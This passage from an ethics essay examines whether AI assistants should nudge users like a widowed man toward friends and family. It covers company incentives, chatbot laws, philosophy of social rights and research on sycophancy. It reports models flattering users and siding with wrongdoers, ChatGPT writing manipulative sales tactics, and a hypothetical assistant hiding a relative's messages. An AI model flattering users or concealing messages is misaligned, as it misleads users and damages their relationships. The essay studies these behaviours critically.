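Critics doubt both that companies will encourage human contact and that they will do it for the right reasons. A company that profits from conversation loses business whenever its chatbot sends someone to see a friend. *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a hypothetical hotel that gives guests a chatbot concierge, hoping they will like it, keep talking, and perhaps book a longer stay. Sunstein likewise warns that the designers of choice engines may want people's money or time, and might exploit biases instead of correcting them. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars, it supplied ten techniques,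 with some ethical remarks at the beginning and end.

The strength of this suspicion depends on how the company makes money. If it sells advertising or charges by use, it loses revenue when Daniel spends an evening with his sister. If he pays a flat monthly fee, the company pays for the computing power that each hour of conversation uses, so it profits most from subscribers who rarely log in. But it still needs him to value the product enough to renew, so a subscription weakens its incentive to keep him talking without removing it.

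The other suspicion is that a show of concern is meant to protect the company. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. A new California law has since given companies another reason to worry about lawsuits. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) advises them to comply promptly, which may mean revising their disclosures and adding safety protocols, because they could face damages claims. Any competent lawyer would give this advice, but a company that follows it to protect itself in court may prefer a suggestion that looks good in a transcript to one that helps the user.

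Both suspicions can be true of the same product. An assistant could keep Daniel talking all evening and also recommend that he speak to a professional whenever he sounds sad.

Encouragement can be useful even when the company's motives are bad, just as a smoke alarm fitted to satisfy an insurer still detects smoke. But a company that sends Daniel to his sister only to protect itself isn't being paternalistic, because it isn't acting for his good, and it can't appeal to his good to excuse the intrusion. Outsiders can rarely establish a company's motives, so they would do better to look at what the assistant does. Giving every sad user the same referral suggests self-protection. If the assistant helps a user find someone suitable and continues the conversation in the meantime, the company is at least doing more than protecting itself from lawsuits.

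### Should anyone promote a way of living?

Even a government or company that has no selfish motive and sincerely believes that people live better together faces an objection from political philosophy. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that free people will always disagree about what makes a life good, and that basic political arrangements should rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Philosophers use the term *neutrality* for the requirement that governments not favour one view of the good life.

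A neutral government can still act against loneliness that damages health, because people with very different values want to be healthy. It couldn't rely on the claim that a life among friends is better than a solitary one, because a contemplative nun or a man who has always been happiest alone might reject it.

Rawls was writing about political power, and private bodies don't have to be neutral. A church's chatbot, for example, can favor prayer. It's less clear whether a general assistant with a billion users should be neutral. It can't fine or imprison anyone, but it can promote the same view of how to live to a very large number of people. If Daniel had chosen an assistant because it promised to get him out of the house, he couldn't complain that it wasn't neutral. But he chose his for conversation and help with letters, so it has good reason to be cautious about taking sides.

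*Perfectionists* reply that governments should help people to live well and can't avoid relying on some view of what living well involves. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that autonomy is valuable when people use it to pursue worthwhile things, and that it requires an adequate range of worthwhile options, which governments should help to provide. *Beyond Public Reason Liberalism* (Mang 2015) defends a moderate perfectionism against several objections, including the one based on Rawls's ideas.

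Quong suspects that perfectionism leads back to paternalism. If a government funds opera because opera is good for people, it seems to assume that they wouldn't spend the money well themselves. This argument is less persuasive for social life, because some social goods need many people at once. Someone who manages money well still can't buy a choir with a tax refund, so a council that pays for a choir's hall doesn't imply anything about that person's judgement.

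Raz's view supports creating options much more than it supports pressing people to take them, because he also values autonomy. A perfectionist could want the council to fund the choir and the assistant to have its meeting times, but still object if the assistant mentioned the choir to Daniel every Tuesday.

### What the laws require

Governments have started to regulate companion chatbots, and their laws show how far they claim the authority to shape people's social lives. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service, so it could well cover a general assistant like Daniel's.

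Under this law, companies must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. They must also have a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

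These requirements all protect people from deception or serious harm, and they leave adults free to live as they choose. A company can comply without suggesting that a healthy adult see a friend. The California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243* (2025), describes the bill as a response to the risk of emotional manipulation, but the enacted text doesn't prohibit a chatbot from pleading with an adult not to leave. From July 2027, companies must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, but not whether anyone got help.

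California has since gone much further for children. According to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), the governor signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's public support. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the law replaces the 2025 rules for minors. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements don't apply until July. By default, chatbots will limit children to an hour of continuous use and two hours a day, send them no push notifications, and keep little or no lasting memory. Only a parent can change these settings.

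Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, or from discouraging children from taking health or safety worries to a suitable adult. The California State Senate says the law is partly aimed at manipulative replies that foster reliance and isolate children from friends and family. This rule comes closer to protecting a way of life, a childhood spent largely among people. But it can also be defended as protection from harm, and children have a weaker claim than Daniel to reject it. Even here, the listed duties are meant to keep chatbots from driving children away from other people and don't require chatbots to urge them to make friends.

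Adam's Law could affect Daniel too, even though he is 68. Companies must determine users' ages or give everyone the children's protections. If his assistant's developer chose the second option, it would have to limit him to two hours a day until it knew that he wasn't a child.

New York legislated before California, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that the two states' laws have similar provisions on transparency and safety. As enacted in 2025, New York's law requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. It also requires them to remind users, adults as well as children, that the chatbot isn't human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. Daniel would find these reminders tedious, but they involve no judgment about whom he ought to see.

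China's internet regulator took a broader approach in the draft measures on human-like AI services that it published for comment in December 2025. The draft would prohibit companies from making it a design goal to replace social interaction. Companies would have to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use and guide older users to name an emergency contact. They also couldn't offer older people a simulation of a relative. These are proposals and may not reflect what companies must now do.

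The emergency contact provision plainly protects people from harm. The rule on replacing social interaction is more ambiguous, because a regulator could defend it as preventing dependence or as preserving human company for its own sake. The Chinese draft would stop a firm from designing a substitute for human company even for an informed adult who wants one and comes to no harm from it, which a law meant only to prevent harm would have no reason to do. The ban on simulating relatives for older people raises the same question more painfully. If Daniel wanted to hear a simulation of his late wife's voice in the evenings, and knew exactly what he was listening to, the ban would still override his choice.

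## What other people are owed

Daniel, an adult who spends his evenings with a simulation of his late wife, may be harming only himself, if anyone. But suppose his sister lives alone, has broken her wrist and can't drive. If the assistant brings her up because she needs a lift to the hospital, the developer isn't steering Daniel for his own good, so the charge of paternalism doesn't apply.

One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether the developer would still want the assistant to mention her if the visit did Daniel no good. If so, the reason for the encouragement is her need. If the developer mainly wants Daniel out of the house, and has the assistant talk about her wrist because he's more likely to listen, the encouragement is still paternalistic and rather sly.

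### A right against social deprivation

Brownlee argues in *A Human Right against Social Deprivation* (2013) that everyone has a claim on others for some human contact. She uses "social deprivation" to mean a lasting lack of decent, minimally supportive contact, whether or not the person is poor.

Brownlee builds on Henry Shue's argument about food. Someone too malnourished to think clearly can't use any right that requires clear thought, so the other rights depend on the right to food. Brownlee argues that isolation can do the same damage. Children who grow up without enough care may never fully recover, and some prisoners who spend long periods alone forget facts, hallucinate and injure themselves. She concludes that people need human contact to use their other rights, and that they don't forfeit their right to it by behaving badly.

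This evidence comes largely from extreme cases, so it supports a right to a minimum. A man who rings his sister every Sunday is well above that. Brownlee's later book, *Being Sure of Each Other* (2020), also covers less extreme cases. In her review, Stephanie Collins picks out the example of an agonisingly lonely older person who has enough money but whose children are distant and who has no surviving spouse or friends. Brownlee thinks this person's rights have been infringed, though many people would call the situation only sad.

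The right gives no reason to object to solitude that people choose. Brownlee compares nuns and explorers who seek solitude to people who fast, whose choice doesn't cast doubt on anyone's right to food. But like the political theorist Brian Barry, she suspects that people who withdraw from hostile surroundings may not really be choosing to.

It also doesn't follow that everyone must befriend every lonely person. Brownlee thinks that everyone has a reason to make sure a child gets care, but only a few people have the job of providing it. If they fail, the responsibility spreads to others who are well placed to help. Coverdale (2022), in *Social connection, interdependence, and being sure of ourselves*, discusses Brownlee's example of Kevin, a small boy whose parents work long hours and who trails after his grumpy retired neighbour, Mr Gustafson. Brownlee thinks that Mr Gustafson has some duty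 to put up with Kevin, even when it's a burden, because he is nearby and knows the situation. Coverdale agrees, but adds that there must be a limit, since Mr Gustafson may need to rest or visit a sick friend.

### The need to contribute

Brownlee's book adds that people need to support others as well as receive support, and that this need is also strong enough to ground a right. If Daniel's family decided he was too fragile for anyone to ask him for anything, they might be wronging him, even if they meant well.

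Brownlee's earlier paper describes Nyumbani Village in Kenya, which brought together 750 children who had lost their parents and 250 older people who had lost their children to AIDS. Its admirers praised the love the children received. Brownlee points out that the village also met the social needs of the elders, who again had children to raise.

An assistant that describes company only as something good for Daniel leaves out what other people are owed. If it said "Your sister can't drive until January" instead of "you'd feel better if you got out," it would treat him as someone with something to give rather than someone with a problem.

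People can contribute to others' lives without leaving the house. Coverdale describes Mats Steen, a Norwegian with muscular dystrophy who spent most of his time alone in his room playing *World of Warcraft*, which saddened his parents. When he died, players across Europe sent condolences, and some travelled to Oslo for his funeral. An assistant that valued only in-person contact would have encouraged him to spend less time with these friends.

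### Can anyone have a duty to be a friend?

Friendship is much more to ask of someone than a lift to the hospital, but Collins argued in 2013 that people sometimes have duties to try to form close relationships. Most people think they should do more for their friends than for strangers. If the justification is that close relationships do people a great deal of good, that is also a reason to help new ones form.

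Collins has since explained, in *A Human Right to Relationships?*, why this doesn't give every person a right to a friend. Nobody can be close to eight billion people, so it is unclear who would owe friendship to whom. It may also be too much to ask anyone to become close to a person they don't like, and someone who visits only out of duty isn't quite a friend.

Collins thinks individuals owe each other some honest thought about whom they are inclined to be close to and why, and an effort to change any reasons that leave people out. A woman might notice that she stopped inviting Daniel to dinner after his wife died because she likes to seat couples. She can meet this duty without becoming his friend. Collins admits that this is a weakness, because everyone could meet the duty and some people would still be alone.

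She thinks that people who are already close jointly have a stronger claim. Outsiders should respect, protect and promote their relationship, as long as the burden isn't out of proportion. They can do this from duty without spoiling the relationship, because they aren't the ones who have to feel affection.

This fits the developer of an AI system better than a duty of friendship would. The company is an outsider to Daniel's relationship with his sister, so it should at least avoid damaging the relationship. Whether it should also promote the relationship is less clear. Collins treats closeness as an opportunity that people may turn down, and if Daniel has turned it down, the company has nothing to promote.

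### Care ethics, and what an AI can contribute

*Care ethics* starts from the work of meeting particular people's needs and from the responsibilities that come with relationships, many of them unchosen. Virginia Held's *The Ethics of Care* (2006) treats people as dependent on one another from the start, rather than as separate individuals who may decide to cooperate. Eva Feder Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) argues that people who look after dependents need support themselves, because the work leaves them less able to look after their own interests.

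Joan Tronto's *Moral Boundaries* (1993) names four qualities of good care: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. To care well for his sister, Daniel would have to notice that she isn't managing her shopping, accept that helping her is partly his responsibility, buy the right things, and find out whether the help suited her. She may say she would much rather he drove her to the shop than had her shopping delivered.

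On the usual view of current AI systems, the assistant has none of these duties to her, and it can't drive her to the shop. But it could help Daniel notice that she has mentioned her wrist in three emails, or explain which jars a person can open with one hand. It is least able to help with responsiveness, because only she can tell him whether he has got it right. An assistant that automatically sent her groceries might do the job well but remove an occasion for Daniel to ask her what she needs.

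An AI system can also make a user less likely to do what he owes another person, for example by hiding her messages to protect his quiet evenings or telling him she is exaggerating.

None of this gives the assistant standing to lecture Daniel. Steering him for his sister's sake avoids paternalism but can easily become moralising. The claim is hers, so she should normally be the one to press it. She may prefer to waive it, and the assistant can't assume she wants him there.

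### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Telling people that they've done nothing wrong can hinder them. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, measures how common sycophancy is and how it affects people who have fallen out with someone.

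In one study, 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. A model replied that this was "unconventional" but seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) dates the tests to between March and August 2025, so current models may behave differently.

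The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real quarrel from their past. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, after flattery | Willingness to repair the conflict |
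|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Willingness to repair meant agreeing that one should apologise, do something to make things better, or change one's behaviour. In messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. These effects were the same whether people thought a human or an AI had written the reply. People also trusted the flattering AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

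The live chat is the most realistic of the three, and its effect on repair was the smallest, at about half a point on a seven-point scale. It measured people's intentions right after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

A bigger problem is that the experiments compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Criticism may have made people more apologetic, which would explain part of the gap. In the live chat, the critical version disapproved of everyone assigned to it, presumably including some people who had been in the right. If Daniel's sister had bullied him, he wouldn't owe her an apology, and a chatbot that talked him into making one wouldn't be helping him.

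Two of the same researchers took part in a later project that did include a neutral AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,099 people in which one conversation with a flattering AI didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral AI did. This suggests that disapproval produced some of the effect in the *Science* paper. But Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as agreement, so a neutral AI may also be mildly flattering.

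Ibrahim and colleagues also had 1,364 people either use no AI or discuss personal matters with one every other day for three weeks. Some of the AI users talked to a flattering version and others to a neutral one. At the end, those with the flattering version were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family.

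Flattery probably does some harm to what people owe each other, but how much is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. An assistant could help correct that omission however large the harm is. If Daniel complains about a row with his sister, the assistant could ask what she would say happened, which brings her side into the conversation without deciding that she is right.

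### Solving the problem without the people

An assistant can also give sensible advice that leaves other people out. In *Why agreeable AI could weaken human connection*, published in Pearls and Irritations, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Avni Patel Thompson (2026) imagine a parent whose daughter has a football match from 3.30 to 4.30 and a friend's birthday party from 3 to 5. They expect ChatGPT or Claude to choose the match, because her teammates are counting on her, and perhaps to suggest dropping in on the party before or after.

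They object that this treats the clash as a logistical problem. They expect that if the birthday child's family feels slighted, the AI will reassure the parent that the decision was right, whereas a good friend might suggest apologising. The apology could bring the families closer than they would have been without the clash.

This thought experiment is a little unfair to the chatbot, which chose the match because of a commitment to other children. A better criticism is that the chatbot answers too early, before anyone has asked whether the birthday girl invited only three people or whether the team has plenty of substitutes. The parent could find out with two phone calls, which would also show both families that they mattered.

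Agents that can send messages make it easier to avoid calling people. If a parent's agent declines a party invitation and the other family's agent adjusts the cake order, the problem is solved without the families speaking. Most scheduling should be handled this way, such as moving a dental appointment. But when a decision could disappoint someone, the agent might suggest that the parent call that person, and offer to handle the rest.

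### When everyone's reasonable choice leaves everyone worse off

A group of people can lose something even if none of them neglects a particular duty. A friend who is free in the evenings is useful to others even on nights when they don't call, because they know they could. Someone who spends those evenings with an AI may be making a reasonable choice, but everyone who might have called has one fewer person to turn to.

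Suppose, for example, that ten friends each decide whether to keep their evenings free for one another (the numbers here are invented). Each person who does so is worth 1 point to each of the other nine. A person who spends the evenings with an AI instead gains 4 points and can still call on any friends who remain free.

| Friends who stay free | Points for each friend who stays free | Points for each friend who turns to AI |
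|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | – |
| 9 | 8 | 13 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 4 |

Each person gains 4 points by turning to the AI, whatever the others do. But if everyone does, they each end up with 4 points instead of 9. The last person who hasn't turned to the AI does worst, because she has nobody left to call.

The result depends on how good AI company is. If an evening with it were worth 10 points, everyone would be better off after the change. Someone who thinks AI can't supply relational goods will doubt it could be worth that much, while a hedonist has no reason to rule it out. The example also assumes that people who turn to AI still value being able to call their friends. If they stopped caring about that, the loss would fall on the people who don't use AI.

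It is uncertain whether this is happening. Some experiments have found that AI use displaces a little human contact, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no fall in social time over three weeks. *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* (Teixeira, Shergill and Laban, 2026) argues that people spread the habits they form with chatbots when they interact with one another, so the effect could be larger than studies of individual users would show. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Even If AI Can Cure Loneliness — Should It?* warns that products which replicate connection may irreversibly change social norms.

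In her book, Brownlee asks what would happen if everybody associated only as they pleased. Some people would be left with nobody, so she concludes that no one has an unlimited permission to associate as they please. This is a good argument that everyone should leave some room for others, but it doesn't show that Daniel in particular must give up his Tuesdays.

Encouraging one person at a time is a poor solution because it may leave that person waiting to hear from friends. Collins argues in her review that people who follow a demanding social norm alone can end up exploited and exhausted, so their duty may be to help establish the norm rather than to act as if it already existed. An assistant could help a group of friends agree to keep Thursdays free once enough of them had signed up, so that nobody would have to go first and everybody involved would have agreed to it.

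### Lonely users and the freedom not to associate

This reasoning can make lonely people sound like an untapped resource. Daniel is grieving, and the assistant would be sending him out because someone else could benefit.

A defender can answer that everyone has these claims and owes something to others, so Daniel owes no more than anyone else. That is fair, but lonely people may have the least to give. News Anyway reports that when OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering, some users asked for the old version back because they had "never had anyone in my life be supportive of me". If other people have failed them so badly, it would be perverse to begin by reminding them of their duties.

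OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance assess how a model responds to users who depend on it. An assistant concerned with what people owe each other would pay at least as much attention to users who have plenty of friends. For example, it might ask a woman planning a dinner for eight whether she'd like to invite the widower next door, whom she mentioned last week.

Freedom of association is a harder objection, because it includes the freedom not to associate. Brownlee thinks that people's need for contact can outweigh this freedom, and that even ignoring a stranger's hello can be morally wrong. Collins finds this strange, and suggests that such rudeness breaks a social norm rather than a moral one. Coverdale points out that a parent may have to cut off a violent adult child to protect the rest of the family, even though this leaves a real need unmet.

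A person can have a moral duty that nobody else may enforce. Daniel may owe his sister a lift, but that doesn't entitle a company, or his neighbours, to press him to give her one. If she emails to ask, an assistant that hid the request from him would wrong them both. If he decides not to go, the assistant can help him write a considerate refusal and perhaps find her a taxi.

### Who does the work

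When an assistant suggests that someone contact a friend, the friend has to respond. Many families have one person whom everyone calls, often a woman who already looks after someone else. If three brothers' assistants each suggest calling the same sister, none of the assistants can tell that she has been on the phone all evening.

Care ethicists are well placed to make this objection because they have long complained that societies rely on caring work without noticing who does it. Coverdale cites the view that care which demands self-sacrifice is distorted, and that mature care attends to both people's needs. A considerate assistant would therefore ask how the sister is coping before suggesting that Daniel turn to her for support, and would think of other people he might call.

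Talking to an AI is sometimes more considerate to a friend or relative than turning to them again. If Daniel wants to go over the last week of his wife's life for the fifth time, telling the assistant may leave his sister with the energy to enjoy Sunday lunch. An assistant that encouraged him to talk to his sister without considering the strain on her could damage the relationship it was meant to support.

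Governments might also find this encouragement convenient. Brownlee holds that the duties attached to the right she defends fall mainly on governments, and that they may have to provide places and occasions for people to meet. A chatbot's suggestion costs almost nothing by comparison, so a council that has closed its day centre could point to the chatbot as a replacement.

An essay on the blog Practical Ethics argues that a person can help the hungry by paying for food, but can't fulfill a duty of friendship through taxes, because a government can't pay people to be real friends. A government can still pay for places where friendships start and for buses to get people there. The essay supports the idea of a duty to ensure that lonely people have ways to make friends.

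An assistant can suggest a lunch club only if one exists. Daniel's sister has a broken wrist and no car. If the assistant finds nowhere she could get to and advises her to reach out to people instead, it makes the council's failure look like her own.

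## Weighing the principles in hard cases

Daniel's sister would like a visit, which might do them both good, but Daniel has asked his assistant to stop sending him out to meet people. These facts give the assistant's developer conflicting reasons, so the developer needs a way to combine them.

Suppose a walking group for widowed people starts meeting at the end of Daniel's road. He has often talked about the walks he took with his wife, so he would probably enjoy it. Concern for his wellbeing is a reason for the AI to mention the group, but respect for his autonomy is a reason to say nothing.

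### Ranking, balancing and specification

Under a *strict ranking*, a lower principle counts only after you have fully satisfied the higher ones. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) gives the example of the bioethicist Tristram Engelhardt, who ranked autonomy above beneficence, the duty to do people good. With that order, the assistant never mentions the walking group, and Daniel can predict what it will do. But if his instruction covered all contact with people, the assistant also couldn't suggest ringing a neighbour after a bad fall. The opposite order is worse, because the assistant would override his refusal whenever it predicted that company would do him a little good.

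A developer could instead have the assistant *balance* the principles in each case. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties, none of them absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* discusses his example of someone who prevents a serious accident by breaking a promise to meet another person. Ross thought no general rule could settle how strong each duty is, so people have to use their judgement.

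Most people would agree about the accident, but the walking group is harder. It is free, close by and full of people who have lost a husband or wife. But Daniel gave his instruction because the assistant had already pestered him about a lunch club. A model could reasonably mention the group or not, and its decision might change from one day to the next. Furlan quotes the philosopher Henry Richardson's complaint about the "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding" of this kind of balancing.

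In 1990, Richardson proposed an alternative he called *specification*. You narrow a principle by adding clauses about who should do what, when, where or how, until it gives definite guidance. Whatever satisfies the narrower version must also satisfy the original. In Furlan's medical example, a patient refuses a treatment that would help. You might narrow respect for autonomy to refusals by patients who are competent to decide, and narrow beneficence according to how large and certain the benefit is. If you choose the clauses well, the principles no longer conflict.

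In Daniel's case, the developer could narrow respect for autonomy to "don't suggest social activities unprompted to an adult who has asked you not to and isn't in danger", and beneficence to "tell users about activities that might suit them, if they are open to suggestions". The assistant would then not bring up the walking group, but would mention it if Daniel asked what there was to do at weekends.

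The bioethicist Robert Veatch objects that specification relies on a hidden ranking of the principles. The developer let refusals override beneficence, but it could have let good opportunities override autonomy. The objection is fair because specification doesn't supply the reason for preferring one wording over another. Here the reason is that Daniel knows better than the assistant how he likes to spend his time, and a software company has little standing to correct him.

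More fundamentally, Furlan argues that no finite set of clauses can cover every combination of facts that might matter morally. Even a clear rule leaves questions, such as whether reading out an email about the walking group counts as volunteering an activity.

Specific rules can't replace judgement. Their advantage for a developer is that users and critics can read them, object to a clause, and check whether the assistant follows them. A sensible developer will set a few strict limits, write specific defaults for common situations, and leave the model to weigh the principles in cases the rules don't cover.

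### Vulnerable situations instead of vulnerable groups

*The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) proposes benefit, human flourishing, autonomy and care as minimum requirements for relationships between people and AI, and says that the importance of each depends on the context. Beyond these requirements, it leaves people to work out what kind of relationship with an AI they want, if any.

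*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal, with seven principles for AI systems. One is to promote "interpersonal connectedness", which means strengthening users' relationships with other people instead of replacing them. The others are avoiding harm, doing good, justice, autonomy, respect, and extra protection for groups at unusual risk.

Xu and colleagues' main argument is about how to decide who needs protection. Regulators often list vulnerable groups, such as children and older people, and apply stricter rules to them. Xu and colleagues imagine a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. The rules for older, ill and isolated people might all apply, and might conflict. If the system always follows the strictest rule, the people with the most needs face the most restrictions. The lists also leave out some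 people who may need protection, such as a healthy 40-year-old man whose wife has just left him.

They propose that developers respond to *vulnerability situations* instead. These depend on the user's condition, the topic of conversation, how the relationship with the AI is developing, and product features such as permanent memory. They may threaten the user's body, emotions, beliefs, decisions or relationships, and a single conversation can involve several of these. They still consider belonging to a vulnerable group a reason for extra care, but the situation determines how developers should respond.

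On this view, it matters little that Daniel is a 68-year-old widower and more that he still rings his sister every Sunday. If he had stopped calling her and panicked whenever the app was down, Xu and colleagues would see a threat to his relationships.

They also propose four safeguards:

- **Minimal inference.** The system works out only what it needs for its reply. It can be gentle with Daniel without deciding whether he is depressed.
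- **No persistent classification.** Its assessments expire, so a bad week in March doesn't mark him as lonely in November.
- **Contestability.** Daniel can disagree with an assessment, and his disagreement has to make a difference to how the system treats him.
- **Proportionality and reversibility.** The system matches its response to how serious and immediate the problem is, and prefers steps it can undo.

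The safeguards matter because attempts to protect people can harm them. Xu and colleagues borrow the term *pathogenic vulnerability* for vulnerability that an attempt to help creates or worsens. For example, an assistant that kept telling a lonely man to talk to someone else could convince him that nobody, including the assistant, wanted to listen.

### What a system can detect

Xu and colleagues admit that current systems can't reliably do what they propose, and other research suggests that recognising these situations will be difficult.

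Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 conversations donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They found at least one behaviour relevant to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm connected with the AI in only 10.5%. If a system stepped in at every such behaviour, at most one in six of the conversations it interrupted would contain visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend responding in stages to patterns that recur and build up, rather than to single remarks.

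Researchers don't even agree about which behaviours matter. The behaviour Nguyen and colleagues recorded most often was sharing details of one's private life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) explicitly excludes this as a sign of attachment, however personal the details, unless the user also uses the language of a relationship or depends emotionally on the AI's replies. So when Daniel talks about his marriage, he shows a possible warning sign only by the first standard.

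Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether AI models could find the behaviours that human coders had marked. At least one version of their detector did well enough on 12 of the 14 behaviours. But no version found any of the five cases in which users said they had no need to talk to other people, the behaviour most relevant to encouraging users to connect with others. Five cases are too few to show that a better detector is impossible.

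Access to more of someone's life may not solve the problem. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI models the private Instagram messages of 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and asked the models to predict how each adolescent had answered a set of questionnaires. The models had some success with things that show up in messages, such as discrimination and bad experiences with other young people. But they couldn't tell who felt more supported than others, or who felt that they belonged. They often took a supportive message as evidence that the recipient felt supported.

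The researchers used models they could run privately, and stronger models might do better. But the messages show only that somebody offered support. If Daniel's assistant could read his email, it would see his sister's invitations but not whether they pleased him.

Detectors may also tend to err in one direction. In *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness* (2025), language models using smartphone data overestimated students' loneliness on average. Questionnaires can be inaccurate too. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reports that young adults' own accounts of depending on AI didn't match some of the scales researchers use to measure it. This is a good reason to let users contest an assessment.

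Two parts of the proposal by Xu and colleagues are also in tension. They say that attachment to an AI forms gradually and becomes visible only across many conversations, so the assistant would have to follow Daniel's evenings for months to notice it. But they also want the assistant to infer as little as possible and let its assessments expire. If it kept the conversations and discarded only its conclusions, it would still have to study his private life again for each new assessment.

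Xu and colleagues want the system to step in early and gently, because people who are becoming dependent usually feel that things are going well. That is sometimes true, but this reasoning treats contentment as a possible symptom of dependence, so Daniel can't show that he is fine by saying he is happy. Their principle of respect supports him, because it requires the system to treat a user's own account as evidence rather than as a symptom. For a competent adult, that principle should prevail unless there is some other sign of trouble, such as distress whenever the assistant is unavailable.

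Some of their advice avoids these problems because an assistant can follow it without first working out whether Daniel is lonely. For example, it can avoid using endearments or claiming to understand him as nobody else does.

### How sure the assistant needs to be

Because any detector makes mistakes, the developer has to decide how likely a user must be to benefit before the assistant acts. Doctors face a similar problem when they aren't sure whether a patient has a disease. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable the disease must be before treatment is worth its risks.

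Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations, each with a different user, and 1,000 of these users would benefit from a suggestion to contact someone (these numbers are invented). A detector finds 80% of them, or 800 people. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,000, or 900 people. So it is right about only 800 of the 1,700 people it flags, or 47%.

This detector judges 89% of users correctly, including those it rightly leaves alone. Real detectors may be less accurate. In *Why Are We Lonely?* (2026), GPT-5 judged the loneliness of Reddit users from their posts, and its answers to the individual questions were right 76% of the time for caregivers and 80% for others, though newer models may do better.

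Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the detector is right about someone, *C* the cost of acting when it is wrong, and *p* the probability that it is right. The expected benefit of acting is *p* × *B*, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. The benefit is larger than the cost when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

A mistaken suggestion may only irritate a user for a moment, but a mistaken message to a relative could reveal something private or start a quarrel, and the assistant can't take it back. Each benefit is worth 4 points in the table, which is a generous score for contacting a relative because it implies that doing so helps as much as a suggestion when the detector is right.

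| Action | Cost of a mistake | Probability required | Result for the 1,700 people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user contact someone | 1 point, a quarter of the benefit | 20% | 2,300 points gained |
| Contacting a relative for the user | 16 points, four times the benefit | 80% | 11,200 points lost |

The assistant has a 47% chance of being right, so it may make the suggestion but shouldn't contact the relative. It also shouldn't make the suggestion to all 10,000 users, since only 10% would benefit, which is below the 20% threshold.

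The result depends heavily on how common the problem is. If only 100 of the 10,000 users would benefit, the same detector would correctly flag 80 people and wrongly flag 990. Only 7% of its flags would be correct, so even the suggestion would fail. The results that Nguyen and colleagues report would look worse in practice for the same reason. They tested each detector on samples in which one message in five showed the behaviour, far more than in real conversations.

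Pauker and Kassirer also considered when a doctor should run another test before deciding. An assistant can do the equivalent by asking a question, such as "Would you like me to mention things going on nearby?" A new user can answer with very little effort, and the answer is better evidence than a detector's guess. But even asking imposes on someone who has already refused.

Nobody has measured *B* or *C* for outward encouragement, so a developer that likes the idea can always choose a low estimate of *C*. The developer should publish its estimates, and raise the one for *C* if many users find the suggestions unpleasant.

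### What the calculation leaves out

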